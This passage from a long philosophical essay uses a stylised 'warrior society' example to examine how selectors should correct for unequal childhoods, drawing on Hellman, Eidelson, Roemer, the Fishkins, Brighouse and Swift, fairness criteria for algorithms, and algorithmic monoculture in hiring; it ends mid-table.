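Hellman accepts that other reasons can outweigh the reason not to compound an earlier injustice. An employer has good reasons to want skilled staff, and she grants that her principle may help only applicants whose skills fall slightly short. An insurer that spared battered women the higher price might lose customers to insurers that did not, so she thinks the law may have to require it of all insurers. Selectors will rarely know for certain that injustice caused an applicant's weakness, but Hellman thinks good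 evidence is enough, and that stronger evidence makes the reason stronger.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding an injustice is a distinct wrong, and thinks Hellman's examples trouble us for other reasons. In her insurance example, the battered woman is already badly off through no fault of her own, and it is worse to burden people in that position than others, whatever put them there. An insurer who treats abuse as one more variable also seems to accept it. To remove this appearance of acceptance, Eidelson imagines a prisoner who fails a personality test for violence because he was abused as a child, where the state would use the test even in a world without child abuse. He thinks the state owes this prisoner exactly what it owes others who are equally badly off, equally dangerous and equally responsible for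 their circumstances.

The warrior judges are like the state in that example, because they would want strong recruits even if nobody had ever gone hungry. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen similarly argues that Hellman's duty owes some of its appeal to a separate duty he calls the proportionality duty. Hellman has replied to Eidelson that their intuitions may simply differ.

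We can test the intuition by comparing two equally weak boys, one whose landlord stole his family's grain and one whose family lost it to a flood. Hellman's principle gives the judge a reason to favour the first boy, but Eidelson's view does not. It seems more plausible that the judge owes both boys the same, even if the landlord owes the first one a great deal. Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. If they should, her principle would cover both boys, but it would be hard to distinguish from a general concern for the badly off.

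Eidelson's own argument for correction looks at the future. He calls inequality *patterned* when the worse-off belong disproportionately to a socially recognisable group, and he thinks the pattern does harm that the same amount of inequality would not do if it were scattered. He describes several ways this happens:

- Employers use the visible trait to guess at skills they cannot see. Members of the group expect to be turned down and so have less reason to train, which makes the guess more accurate.
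- Where people mostly live and work among their own group, each person's bad luck also costs the neighbours, who lose a contact or an example.
- Stigma makes the public treat the group's troubles as normal or deserved. Eidelson contrasts American reactions to crack in Black communities with reactions to opioids in white ones.

Accurate selection keeps such a pattern going, and Eidelson says his objection would apply even to an omniscient selector. Real predictions make matters worse because a future star from a disadvantaged group tends to have less in common with other stars than those stars have with each other. A selector who picks the "best bets" will therefore miss more stars from that group.

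Eidelson's argument does not depend on any past wrong or on unfairness to any individual. He thinks the case for breaking up the pattern would be just as strong if it had come about innocently. His argument therefore counts against a minimum height for prison guards, which excludes many women. Hellman's principle does not, because women are not shorter as a result of anyone wronging them. In the warrior society, Eidelson's argument works if people can recognise a non-warrior by name, accent or address. It would be much weaker if the hungry children were scattered among families that nobody could tell apart.

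On Eidelson's argument, the losing child also has no complaint of his own. Selectors would favour non-warriors only because their success improves the pattern, and he accepts that others who are just as badly off would get nothing. The correction must also improve the pattern, so his argument would not support looser lending rules if defaults left the group worse off overall.

Both arguments face the objection that the debt to the non-warriors belongs to society as a whole, since the judges starved nobody. If so, taxes would spread the burden over everyone, while a corrected contest puts it on the rejected warriors' children and on the people the army protects. Eidelson himself notes that an employer who cared most about the worst-off might do better to hire as usual and give them the money saved, because the poorest people seldom have the borderline qualifications that such corrections reward.

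This objection is strong when the selector is a small firm filling an ordinary job. It is weaker for an army or a state university, which act on society's behalf and control places that shape the pattern. Feeding poor children would not bring recruits from non-warrior families into the army until those children had grown up. A selector who accepts a duty to correct for unequal preparation still has to work out how large the correction should be.

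### Ranking people within types

John Roemer has the most developed answer. The method in his *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* begins with a list of circumstances, facts about people that they cannot control and that affect their success. People with very similar circumstances form a *type*. If the list contains sex, race, and rural or urban upbringing, with two values each, and parental income and IQ, with four levels each, there are 2³ × 4² = 128 types. A population of a million would average about 8,000 people per type.

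Roemer assumes that differences within a type are due to effort. To compare people of different types, he uses their positions within their own types rather than their raw effort, because how hard people in a type usually work is itself a result of their circumstances. Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, and Jill, a Black woman from a disadvantaged one, are both at the 60th percentile of income for their types. Roemer counts their efforts as equal, even if Jack spent many more hours studying, provided there is a causal theory of why Jill's circumstances made studying harder.

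Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of Opportunity*, turn this into a rule for choosing policies. Let vᵗ(π, φ) be how much of some advantage a person at percentile π of type t gets under policy φ. The best policy is the one that makes

∫₀¹ minₜ vᵗ(π, φ) dπ

as large as possible. At each percentile, one takes the type that does worst and then adds up those worst results.

In the warrior contest, the advantage can be the chance of a place. An accurate selector admits the top 60% of warriors' children but only the top 4.4% of the others. At every rank where the two groups' chances differ, the others have the lower chance, so the total is 0.044. Taking the top tenth of each group raises the total to 0.1, the maximum when there are places for only a tenth of all children. Drawing lots would also score 0.1, but Roemer wants effort to make a difference.

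Selecting the same share of each type satisfies demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. Roemer's selector also takes the best of each type, whereas a selector could satisfy demographic parity while choosing carelessly in one group.

Roemer's list of circumstances may include IQ, whereas Rawls's principle lets talent count. Roemer intends each society to write its own list, based on what it holds people responsible for. His method therefore cannot settle a dispute between people who disagree about responsibility, such as the wealthy families and the reformers.

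### From percentiles to conditions on algorithms

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, apply these ideas to prediction. They divide a person's features into those for which society may hold the person accountable and those for which it may not. They then compare the benefit a person actually gets from an algorithm, a, with the benefit the person's accountable features justify, d. The difference, u = a − d, is what an algorithm should distribute fairly. They state two versions of the requirement:

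- *Rawlsian*: people with the same effort have the same distribution of u, whatever their circumstances.
- *Luck egalitarian*: people at the same percentile of effort within their type have the same distribution of u.

They illustrate the difference with an example in which years of education represent effort and sex is the circumstance. Two women have five and three years of education, and two men have five and seven. The Rawlsian version gives the man and the woman with five years the same job prospects. The luck egalitarian version gives the woman with five years the same prospects as the man with seven, because each has the most education among their own sex, and it may place the man with five years below them both.

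Existing fairness criteria are special cases of the Rawlsian one, under different assumptions about d. Equalised odds, which requires equal chances for equally qualified people, is the Rawlsian criterion if everyone with the same true outcome deserves the same. Demographic parity is the Rawlsian criterion if everybody deserves the same. This makes the moral assumption behind each criterion explicit. To apply equalised odds to the warrior contest, one must assume that a strong child deserves a place and a weak one does not, however they became strong or weak, which the reformers deny.

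Arif Khan and colleagues accept this treatment of Roemer but reject the treatment of Rawls. They argue that Heidari and colleagues reduce an ideal about whole lives to a test of one decision, so neither demographic parity nor equalised odds expresses Rawls's principle. The education example supports this objection, because Heidari and colleagues say that effort in the Rawlsian version must be inherent to a person and unaffected by circumstances, but years of education depend on circumstances.

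Arif Khan and colleagues propose a way to apply Rawls to a single decision. In their example, Alice and Bob apply to a college. Alice's group scores lower because of its circumstances, but she and Bob are at the same percentile of their own groups. Equal percentiles show equal talent only if talent is spread equally in the two groups, which Khan and colleagues stipulate. A luck egalitarian who follows Roemer admits both and does nothing more. But Alice will probably have to work much harder than Bob to do well on the course. The Rawlsian therefore admits both and continues the correction after selection, giving Alice tutoring and a scholarship so that the two have equal prospects in the next contest.

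In 2017, Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed *counterfactual fairness*, a criterion that applies to individuals rather than groups. Under this criterion, an algorithm is fair to a person if its prediction would have the same distribution had he belonged to another group, with everything about him that group membership does not affect staying the same.

Suppose a warrior upbringing adds 20 points to a child's strength, and the rest, U, comes from the child's own make-up. A warrior's child who scores 70 has a U of 50, and a non-warrior's child who scores 60 has a U of 60. The algorithm meets the criterion if it uses only U, so it ranks the child who scored 60 higher. If U has the same distribution in both groups, selecting the highest values takes the top tenth of each group, as Roemer's method does. The two methods would also agree if upbringing multiplied strength instead of adding to it,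 as long as the order within each group stayed the same.

The calculation requires knowing that food and coaching add 20, and it assumes that every child would gain the same 20 from the same food and coaching. If Fishkin is right that gifts and upbringing interact, nobody can recover a child's U by subtraction.

It is also unclear what changing a person's group would mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann about an algorithm that favours mathematics graduates without knowing anyone's sex. Society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it. If being treated this way is part of what it is to be a man, one cannot change a person's sex in the model without also changing the steering. Naftali Weinberger replies that a causal analysis can still work if it focuses on the signals people use to recognise sex or race.

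Parents' rank is easier to imagine changing than sex, because adoption sometimes changes it. But a change in rank would affect a child's strength only by changing sixteen years of meals, lessons and company. Any estimate of that effect is therefore a guess about how another childhood would have turned out, and it depends on a causal model.

### What the correction costs

In the running example, recruiting the top tenth of each group brings in 100 warriors' children, all strong, and 900 others, of whom 400 are strong. So 500 of the 1,000 recruits meet the standard when they join, compared with all 1,000 under accurate selection. If training then brings half of the weak recruits up to the standard, the army has 750 ready warriors.

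Selectors can also correct by less. The first 400 places for non-warriors' children cost nothing, because 400 of those children are strong. Each further place replaces a strong warrior's child with a weak child from another family. If non-warriors' children get m places, with m between 400 and 900, and training brings a share r of the weak recruits up to the standard, the number who end up ready is

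1,000 − (1 − r)(m − 400)

| Places for non-warriors' children | Ready on joining | Ready after training (r = ½) | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.556 |
| 500 | 900 | 950 | 0.444 |
| 700 | 700 | 850 | 0.222 |
| 900 | 500 | 750 | 0 |

Persistence, the gap between the two groups' chances of a place, falls in proportion to the loss in the quality of the applicants selected. Beyond 400, each step lowers quality by the same amount, because the example divides children only into strong and weak. In a real contest, many applicants miss the standard narrowly, and choosing them over applicants who narrowly meet it would lower quality less.

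Whether the loss in performance lasts depends partly on r. A recruit who is behind because nobody taught him swordsmanship may catch up in a year, but one whose growth was stunted by hunger may never catch up. Someone who favours correction has to find out which kind of weakness is common. Roemer treats this as an empirical question. He imagines a "militant meritocrat" who objects that admitting many disadvantaged students to an elite high school, such as the Bronx High School of Science, will eventually mean worse surgeons. If that proved true, he says, it would show that correction at medical school comes too late and must begin earlier.

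The loss of ready recruits also depends on what happens to the next generation. After a full correction, 900 of the 1,000 warriors come from families that never held a place. Their children now eat well and get coaches, so about 600 of the 1,000 warriors' children are strong. Among the other 9,000 children, who include most of the old warriors' grandchildren, about 400 are strong. These numbers are the same as before because the correction spreads good childhoods more fairly among families without creating more of them. Correcting the next contest would again mean selecting 500 fewer ready recruits, and if the selectors stopped correcting, persistence would immediately return to 0.556.

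In Heidari and Kleinberg's model, helping disadvantaged applicants could make up for the loss it caused because everyone who succeeded joined an advantaged class that could grow. The warrior class is fixed at 1,000 places, so the loss will shrink only if the new warriors' success helps children other than their own. They might teach their old neighbours, or their example might persuade children who thought they could not win to start training, which would reverse Eidelson's cycle of low expectations. If this raised the share of strong children among non-warriors from 4.4% to 10%, the top tenth of each group would all be strong and the correction would no longer admit weak recruits. But if many of the weak recruits failed in public, the share could fall instead.

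### Effort, types and the applicants turned away

Roemer's method never observes effort and instead counts as effort everything that the list of circumstances leaves out, including luck, a generous uncle, or genes for fast running. Roemer and Trannoy point out that this makes measured inequality of opportunity a lower bound, because unrecorded circumstances look like effort. Roemer defends the method by saying that social scientists want to get statistical results approximately right, and that philosophers' counterexamples hold them to an impossible standard. This is a good defence for comparing tax policies or countries, where errors about individuals may matter little, but it is weaker when the method decides which of two children gets a place.

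Selection at sixteen raises a further difficulty, because Roemer thinks that children below some age of consent are not responsible for what they do. If that age is sixteen, he says, everything that happened to a child and everything the child did before then counts as circumstance. None of the effort made before a contest at sixteen would then deserve reward, and a child who got up early to train would deserve her place no more than one who slept. Ranking within types could still help selectors find promising children, since someone who does well despite a bad start may have more room to improve. But the ranking would then be a prediction about ability, which selectors can check against later performance, and not a way of giving children what they deserve.

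Types can also be too coarse. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 non-warriors' children are merchants' children, 300 of them strong, and the other 8,000 are labourers' children, only 100 of them strong. If merchants and labourers count as one type, at least 300 of its 900 places go to merchants' children, so the better-off among the disadvantaged gain most from the correction. Splitting the type would give 100 places to merchants' children and 800 to labourers' children. But then only 300 of the 1,000 recruits would be strong on joining, instead of 500, because 700 of the 800 labourers' children would be weak. Finer types make the correction fairer by Roemer's standard but more expensive. They also need a lot of data, which few countries have. Roemer mentions Sweden, whose registry of all residents allows more than a thousand types.

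The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Norman Daniels object that asking what people are responsible for is intrusive. Roemer replies that a government can study a small random sample and then apply a policy that treats everyone alike. A health ministry, for example, could work out from such a sample how much to spend on each disease, and doctors would never have to ask patients about their habits. This approach works for hospitals but not for a contest, because a selector who ranks people within types must know each applicant's type, which families would have a reason to misreport.

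The applicants who lose from the correction also have a complaint. In the example, 500 strong warriors' children lose their places to weaker children. They did not starve anyone, and some of them trained hard. One answer is that being stronger gives nobody a right to a place, because the places exist for the good they do. But if that good is defending the city, this answer also counts against the correction. A better answer is that any rule disappoints someone, and that these applicants owe much of their lead to a system that kept others hungry. Neither answer will console a sixteen-year-old in a society where losing means losing everything worth having, which is a reason to make the prizes smaller as well as to choose the winners differently.

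Roemer suggests correcting less for unequal preparation the closer a position is to directly serving the public. He thinks early schooling should aim only at equalising children's achievements, and admission to high school largely at equal opportunity. Medical schools should weigh both merit and opportunity, and the examination that licenses surgeons should consider merit alone. His example is professional basketball, where almost nobody wants equal opportunity for short players, because there are few players and millions of fans.

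The warrior society could follow this advice by separating training from service. Suppose its academy took 1,500 trainees: the 600 strong children of warriors and the top 900 others. If training brought half of the 500 weak trainees up to the standard, the army would have 1,250 ready candidates for its 1,000 posts. If they were all equally good and the army chose among them by lot, about 480 posts would go to warriors' children and 520 to others. Persistence would fall from 0.556 to about 0.42, and every serving warrior would be ready. The society would pay for 500 extra trainees, and 250 ready candidates would get no post.

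### What the law allows

American law leaves little room for corrections based on race. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, though universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. In employment, a 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act forbids adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who ranked applicants' test results within racial types, as Roemer's method might require, would break that law.

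The rule against disparate impact requires an employer whose test disproportionately excludes one group to show that the test is a business necessity. It gives nobody extra points. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), Hellman argues that some standard cases of disparate impact are wrong because they compound injustice, while Eidelson defends disparate-impact rules as a way of breaking up patterns of inequality. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing these rules. Workers can still sue under the Civil Rights Act, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, but they can expect less help from the government. Even if fully enforced, the rule would not help the non-warriors much, since an army can easily show that it needs strong soldiers.

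The European Union calls the same idea indirect discrimination. Its directives forbid practices that disadvantage people of a particular race, sex or other protected group, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. They also let member states take positive action. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted rules that prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, as long as the man's individual situation is also considered. It rejected a Swedish rule that preferred candidates of the under-represented sex even when they were less qualified, so an employer who took the top tenth of each sex regardless of how their qualifications compared would probably lose in court. The EU's AI Act classes software that selects students or job applicants as high-risk and requires its makers to examine their data for bias, but data that accurately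 recorded candidates' unequal strength would pass.

Neither the American employment statute nor the EU's equality directives list social class as a protected ground, so a selector in either place is usually allowed to favour applicants from poor families. However, an American college that used poverty as a stand-in for race would risk a lawsuit.

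## Whether childhoods can be equalised, and the case for more paths

Favouring applicants who had a harder start has a drawback, because they arrive less prepared. If all children had equally good childhoods, selectors would have nothing to correct. Many philosophers doubt that any society can achieve this while parents raise their own children. Their doubt is the most serious form of the claim that equal opportunity is impossible, because it concerns childhood as well as selection.

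### The trilemma

The political theorist James Fishkin, the father of Joseph Fishkin, developed this doubt into an argument in *Justice, Equal Opportunity and the Family* (1983). He called the problem a trilemma, meaning a dilemma with three corners. An essay he wrote for Chronicles, an American magazine, describes three principles that liberals tend to accept:

- *Merit*: selectors judge qualifications by fair procedures and choose the most qualified.
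- *Equal life chances*: children's prospects do not vary systematically with arbitrary facts about their birth, such as class, race or sex.
- *Family autonomy*: parents may benefit their children without coercive interference from outside.

The philosopher Eduardo Rivera López gives fuller definitions in his 1996 article *¿Es el "trilema de Fishkin" un verdadero trilema?* (Is "Fishkin's trilemma" a real trilemma?). Under these definitions, native talent does not count as arbitrary, because it would still predict qualifications among children who grew up in equal conditions. The state may also override parents to secure what a child needs for adult life, such as health and literacy.

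A society that keeps both selection by merit and family autonomy ends up with the open warrior contest. Warriors are free to feed and coach their children, and the judges pick the strongest, so 60% of warriors' children win places, compared with 4.4% of other children.

Suppose instead that the society leaves parents alone but insists on equal life chances. The children are still just as unequal at sixteen, so the judges have to overlook some of the difference. Taking the top tenth of each group gives both the same chances, but it turns away 500 warriors' children in favour of weaker children from the other group. James Fishkin notes that selectors would have to do this systematically, throughout society.

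Selection by merit is compatible with equal life chances only if warriors' children and other children are equally likely to be strong at sixteen. As long as warriors have more to give their children, someone must stop them from giving it or cancel its effect. James Fishkin imagines collective child-rearing, or compulsory schools that even out what children gain at home and prevent parents from investing anything extra.

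The argument holds even under good conditions. He assumes that there is no past injustice to repair, that everyone follows the rules, and that the society is about as rich as a modern industrial one. His one realistic addition, that adults hold unequal positions, matters a great deal. If warriors ate and earned the same as everyone else, they would have less to pass on, and losing the competition to become one would matter less. A society can therefore weaken the trilemma by making adults more equal, without giving up any of the three principles. The trilemma would still exist, because some parents would know more about fighting than others.

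James Fishkin concluded that liberals have "ideals without an ideal", meaning they can trade the principles off but cannot combine them in one vision of a just society. He still thought a society should accept any reform that greatly advances one principle without a major loss in another, and reject any that causes a major loss without a comparable gain. In the America of the 1980s, he thought, poor children's prospects could improve a great deal before the principles conflicted. He accepted preferences for applicants who had actually grown up disadvantaged, but objected to preferences based on race alone because they mostly helped the better-off members of each group.

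### Whether moderate principles are compatible

Rivera López replies that liberals should not want any of the three principles in its pure form, even if they were compatible. He argues that parents do not own their children, just as saving a stranger's life does not give someone the right to run it. James Fishkin already accepts this by making an exception for health and literacy.

Equal opportunity also becomes absurd if taken to its limit. Rivera López imagines two athletes competing for one Olympic place after a society has equalised their families, schooling and training. One is still naturally stronger, which is as much a matter of luck as having rich parents. If surgeons could remove that difference too, the athletes would be equally qualified and the selectors would have no basis for choosing. Selection on merit therefore requires some unearned differences. Rivera López accepts that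 selectors should consider only relevant qualifications, but rejects the stronger idea that qualifications must reflect only effort, since the disposition to make an effort is partly inborn and partly learned.

He thinks the principles mostly fit together in these moderate versions. The state can provide equal medical care, schooling and access to higher education. Parents will still differ in the love, attention and encouragement they give, but he thinks these differences frustrate equal opportunity no more than differences in inborn intelligence do. Replacing the family would not remove them, because tutors and children's homes also vary.

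This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a liberal must pick two principles and abandon the third. But James Fishkin also accepted compromise, and he and Rivera López disagree mainly about whether it is a defeat for liberal theory or what liberals should have wanted in the first place. Rivera López also gives up something important, because his version of equal opportunity allows chances to depend on what happens at home. His comparison with inborn intelligence works only if good and bad homes are scattered across the classes, and he says the remaining inequality should not systematically follow parents' economic position. In the warrior society, it would follow their position if confident, well-informed parents were mostly warriors.

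### Bedtime stories and private schools

Rawls saw that the family would produce unequal chances even where his own principle of equal opportunity was satisfied. "Is the family to be abolished then?" he asked, and answered that equal opportunity, taken by itself and given a certain primacy, "inclines in this direction". He thought this was much less urgent once his other principles were in place. If inequalities must benefit the worst-off, a child with unhelpful parents has less to lose. This answer doesn't apply to the warrior society, where the losers get nothing worth having.

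Brighouse and Swift, in *Legitimate Parental Partiality* (2009), agree that a society with families and unequal opportunity is better than one with equal opportunity and no families. But they deny that this entitles parents to do whatever they like for their children. They ask which activities parents and children need for the relationship that makes families valuable. Children need loving attention from a particular adult and the security of knowing that someone has a special duty to care for them. Many adults flourish through an intimate relationship in which they are responsible for a child.

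Reading bedtime stories serves these needs because parent and child are close together, share an experience and get to know each other. Taking a child to church or enrolling her in a cricket club can do the same. Sending her to an expensive private school to improve her chances of a good job normally does not, and neither does setting up a trust fund. Brighouse and Swift conclude that the state must permit the stories even though they give some children an advantage, but that parents cannot defend the school or the trust fund by appealing to the value of the family.

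Their test protects some of the most useful things that warriors do for their children. A society could ban private fencing masters without damaging family life, but a mother teaching her daughter to fence in the garden is much like a father reading his child a story. Brighouse and Swift admit the difficulty, and cite research suggesting that parenting styles may affect children's later income at least as much as the money parents pass on to them.

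Brighouse and Swift also look for ways to reduce the advantage without forbidding the activity that produces it. In a 2006 draft of the article, they suppose that fifteen minutes of stories every evening raises a child's future income, and that educated parents read to their children more. The state might then encourage other parents to read, or reduce wage inequality so that the stories make less difference to income, but it should not force anyone to read. Even private tuition may be acceptable for a poor child, because it may give her only the chances she would have had in a fair society.

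In *Children, Partiality, and Equality*, O'Brien (2022) questions whether parents' interests should come first. He asks what Brighouse and Swift's supporters would think if a state promoted equal opportunity by intruding on protected activities such as bedtime stories. They might see nothing good in it, something good that has no bearing on justice, or a gain in justice that other considerations of justice outweigh. O'Brien argues that liberal egalitarians should take seriously the opposite approach of putting equality before parents' freedom to favour their children. He says that whether this approach is better depends on how heavily people's interest in parenting weighs against their interest in equal opportunity, and on how one measures the badness of unequal opportunity.

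### Joseph Fishkin's three reasons

Joseph Fishkin draws a more radical conclusion than his father. In a Brookings commentary, he writes that equal opportunity "cannot actually be achieved", and gives three reasons.

His first reason is the family. Fishkin illustrates it by asking what it would take to give American children an equal opportunity to compete in the Winter Olympics. The United States has only two tracks for bobsled, luge and skeleton, in Lake Placid and Park City. A girl in Florida with the potential to win a skiing medal would probably never form the ambition. The government could perhaps build more tracks, but it would also have to stop devoted parents from spending thousands of hours on the slopes with their children, which he considers impossible and dystopian. He told The Inequality Podcast that he would not want equal parenting even in an ideal world, because it would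 mean making everyone bring up children in much the same way.

The second is that merit always includes past advantage, so he thinks no test can separate the two. The third is that people want different things and need different help, so it is unclear when their opportunities are equal. Even if a society took all its children from their parents, as Plato proposed in the *Republic*, one child might need glasses and another an aide to keep him on task.

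The third reason is the weakest. Most people would say that giving glasses to the child who needs them makes opportunities more equal. The example shows that equal opportunity does not mean identical treatment, and few egalitarians think it does. Albertsen similarly objects that an egalitarian can aim for opportunities of equal worth, judged partly by what each person values and can use.

He argues that there is no fair place for a starting gate, in answer to people who think of life as a race and ask only that everyone start level. If the gate is at sixteen, some runners will already have had ten years of coaching. If it is at six, children will already have different vocabularies, and their families will go on helping them unequally afterwards. Even if it is at birth, children who do a little better early on will attract more teaching and pull further ahead. In a passage that Jain and colleagues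 quote, he says that the earliest opportunities therefore "take on an outsized significance".

Like Chambers's criticism of a single Moment of Equal Opportunity, this counts against equalising opportunity once and then ignoring it. A society that keeps reducing unfair differences at every age avoids this objection and needs no gate, but it must decide how much of each success people may keep and build on.

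### From "not fully" to "not at all"

*In Praise of Unachievable Goals* (Brookings, 2014), a reply to Joseph Fishkin, objects that an ideal can be worth pursuing even if nobody can fully reach it. That is correct, but Fishkin does not recommend giving up. He says free public warrior academies, starting before primary school, would "help a lot", and that public policy can restrain the inequalities parents create.

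Williams's test is whether further reform could remove the losers' disadvantage. Suppose, using invented figures, that feeding every child in the warrior society cut the number of places going to warriors' children from 600 to 400, that free sword schools then cut it to 250, and that a ban on private tutors cut it to 200. Persistence would fall from 0.556 to 0.33, then 0.17 and finally 0.11. The remaining advantage would come from what warrior parents say and do at home, and it may be the only part that is impossible to remove.

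Data from real countries also suggest that the family does not alone determine the level of persistence. Parents raise their own children in both Denmark and Brazil, yet by the rough conversion of income data given earlier, persistence at the top is about 0.1 in Denmark and 0.3 in Brazil. Some of the difference may have causes other than upbringing, but policy very likely explains part of it.

Williams's test is less clear about the last 0.11, which a state could remove by taking children from their parents. Williams asked whether a disadvantage is curable but said little about what harm the cure may do. Someone who thinks abolishing the family would be a terrible wrong can say the remaining inequality is not curable in any sense that matters. Someone else can say it is unfair but society is right to tolerate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the difference between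 these descriptions may not be substantive, since both people accept the same inequality for the same reason.

### Opportunity pluralism

Joseph Fishkin's own proposal starts from a different complaint about the warrior society. Even if every child entered an excellent warrior academy at birth and all had equal chances, nine in ten would still lose and have nothing else to hope for. A child who would have made a fine scribe or potter would have no use for her gifts. According to Brookings' *From Bottlenecks to Opportunity Pluralism*, Fishkin asks why so much in such a society depends on one test.

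He thinks people value equal opportunity largely because opportunities let them shape their own lives. A society should therefore offer more people more ways to live well, an aim he calls *opportunity pluralism*. It has four principles:

1. People hold a variety of values and goals, so that they do not all want the same prize.
2. As many valued goods as possible do not depend on how one ranks against others, and as many valued roles as possible are not competitive.
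3. Many paths lead to these goods and roles, with as few bottlenecks as possible along the way.
4. Many different people and institutions have the authority to decide such things.

A *bottleneck* is a narrow place that people must pass through to reach many later opportunities. It may be a qualification such as a degree, an ability such as reading, or a good such as money, which buys access to most other things. A society can help people through a bottleneck, for example by teaching everyone to read, or around it, for example by creating good jobs that do not require a degree.

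Since societies have too many bottlenecks to fix at once, Joseph Fishkin ranks them on two scales. *Severity* combines pervasiveness (how many people and opportunities the bottleneck affects) with strictness (whether it is an absolute bar, a strong preference or a mild one). *Legitimacy* is how well the bottleneck serves a legitimate goal. The warrior contest is as severe as possible, because it controls everything worth having and nobody can get round it. It is fairly legitimate for choosing soldiers, but not for deciding who gets every other good thing. A religious college's rule of admitting only believers may be arbitrary, but it does little harm if other colleges lead to the same jobs.

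For Joseph Fishkin, a legitimate bottleneck can still be a serious problem if it is severe enough, so the accuracy of the warrior test does not settle the matter. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds his account of legitimacy less convincing, because the goal a bottleneck serves may itself be illegitimate and Fishkin does not explain how to tell when it is. Albertsen also wonders how useful such a broad definition is.

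Joseph Fishkin criticises Germany's academic secondary school, the *Gymnasium*, because admission to it determines early in life who can go to university. He prefers American community colleges, which take students of any age and let them change direction. He also thinks the United States should copy Germany's respected technical training, which leads to skilled careers without a four-year degree. Steven Durlauf, his host on The Inequality Podcast, added that there is no reason why universities such as Yale and Chicago cannot be much larger. People who argue about admissions usually assume that the number of places is fixed.

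### Five things that could be plural

Jain and colleagues apply this theory to selection by algorithm. They fear that organisations which once judged people in different ways will come to use the same software or the same data, a situation that computer scientists call *algorithmic monoculture*. The obvious remedy is variety, but they point out that there are five things a society could vary:

1. the components of the algorithms, such as the type of model or the goal that its makers train it to pursue;
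2. the features or criteria on which the algorithms judge people;
3. the decision process around the algorithm, such as when a human steps in;
4. the organisations that make the decisions;
5. the opportunities themselves, so that people with different skills, identities and histories have several chances at things they value.

They argue that only plural opportunity is necessary, and that the other kinds are valuable only if they help to bring it about. They imagine two cases to show that plural opportunity can exist without the other kinds, and vice versa. In the first, one algorithm ranks everybody in a very rich society. The top 99% get a good standard of living and a free choice of work, and the algorithm changes each year so that a different 1% miss out. Although there is one decision-maker and one criterion, nearly everyone has good opportunities and those who miss out soon get another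 chance. In the second, a hundred firms use a hundred different algorithms that all happen to favour the same few people, so the variety doesn't help anyone else.

This priority is sensible, but whoever controls the imaginary society's one algorithm could change the rules and ruin anybody. Joseph Fishkin wants many decision-makers partly to prevent one from having so much control, which is a reason to value them even while opportunities are plentiful.

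### One filter and ten employers

Suppose 1,000 people, all able to do the work, each apply to the same ten employers. Every employer screens résumés with a software filter that wrongly rejects 20% of these applicants. The results depend on how many filters there are and whether their mistakes are independent.

| Filters in use | Wrongful rejections in total | Applicants whom all ten employers reject |
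|---|---|---|
| One, shared by all ten | 2,000 | 200 |
| Two, with five employers each | 2,000 | 40 |
| One shared by six, and four others | 2,000 | fewer than 1 |
| Ten | 2,000 | almost certainly none |

The total number of mistakes is the same in each row. With ten independent filters, an applicant gets two rejections on average and has eight other chances. With one shared filter, the same 200 people are rejected everywhere and the other 800 pass. An auditor who checked a single employer would find a 20% error rate in each row, and would have to compare employers to see the difference. Jain and colleagues therefore want the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, to collect data on who gets rejected across a whole sector.

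The third row is closest to the sharing that Jain and colleagues describe. They cite a 2023 report that more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used the same screening service. In the example, 200 people lose six chances, but nearly all of them pass the filter of at least one of the four other employers. This works only if the other filters make different mistakes, and recent evidence suggests that many do not. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models, partly on résumé screening. The models' mistakes overlapped substantially, and the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them on different designs. Buying from several vendors may therefore give employers less variety than they expect.

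In the 2026 study of pymetrics, which scored job applicants through online games, the algorithm rejected about 42% of applicants for the average position. If every employer used the same verdict, those 42% would be rejected everywhere. If the verdicts were independent, only about 1.3% would be rejected five times in a row. The true figure probably lies in between, because pymetrics trained a separate model for each job but measured applicants with the same games.

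Courts have begun to consider shared software too. Derek Mobley says more than a hundred employers using Workday's software turned him down. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue an age-discrimination claim against Workday on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates. Because the claim depends on age, it would not help a young applicant whom the same software rejected everywhere for some odd feature of his résumé.

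Separate filters can also shut out the same people if they all penalise the same thing. Jain and colleagues give the example of gaps in employment, which may come from illness or caring for children. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants have such a gap and ten unrelated filters all penalise it, those 50 will fail ten times. Employers could let applicants explain a gap, or pick at random among people whom the software cannot reliably tell apart. Jain and colleagues think employers would benefit too, because when they all follow one ranking, they compete for the same people and repeat the same errors, which can lower the overall quality of their hires.

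All of this helps people whom an algorithm misjudges, but the judges are right that the child of a non-warrior is weak. He would fail every accurate test of strength, whoever designed it. Variety among accurate selectors helps him only if some of them select for qualities other than strength and he has had the chance to develop those qualities.

### What more paths leave unsolved

Some positions will always be scarce. A country has one supreme court, and Joseph Fishkin calls the question of who should get coveted places "unavoidable". More paths make the outcome matter less to those who miss out, but they do not settle who should get the scarce places. The warrior society could add potters and scribes and still choose all its generals from warriors' children. If the generals then make the laws, the other occupations may not stay attractive for long.

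Advantaged parents may also make the best use of many paths. Suppose the society adds four more callings, each as good as being a warrior and each with 1,000 places. In one version, a warrior upbringing helps equally in all five, so warriors' children have a 60% chance of meeting the standard in each, and other children have a 4.4% chance. In another, it helps only with fighting, and everyone has a 10% chance in each of the other four. If success in each calling is independent of success in the others, the chances of qualifying for at least one are as follows.

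| | Warriors' children | Other children | Number of other children who qualify |
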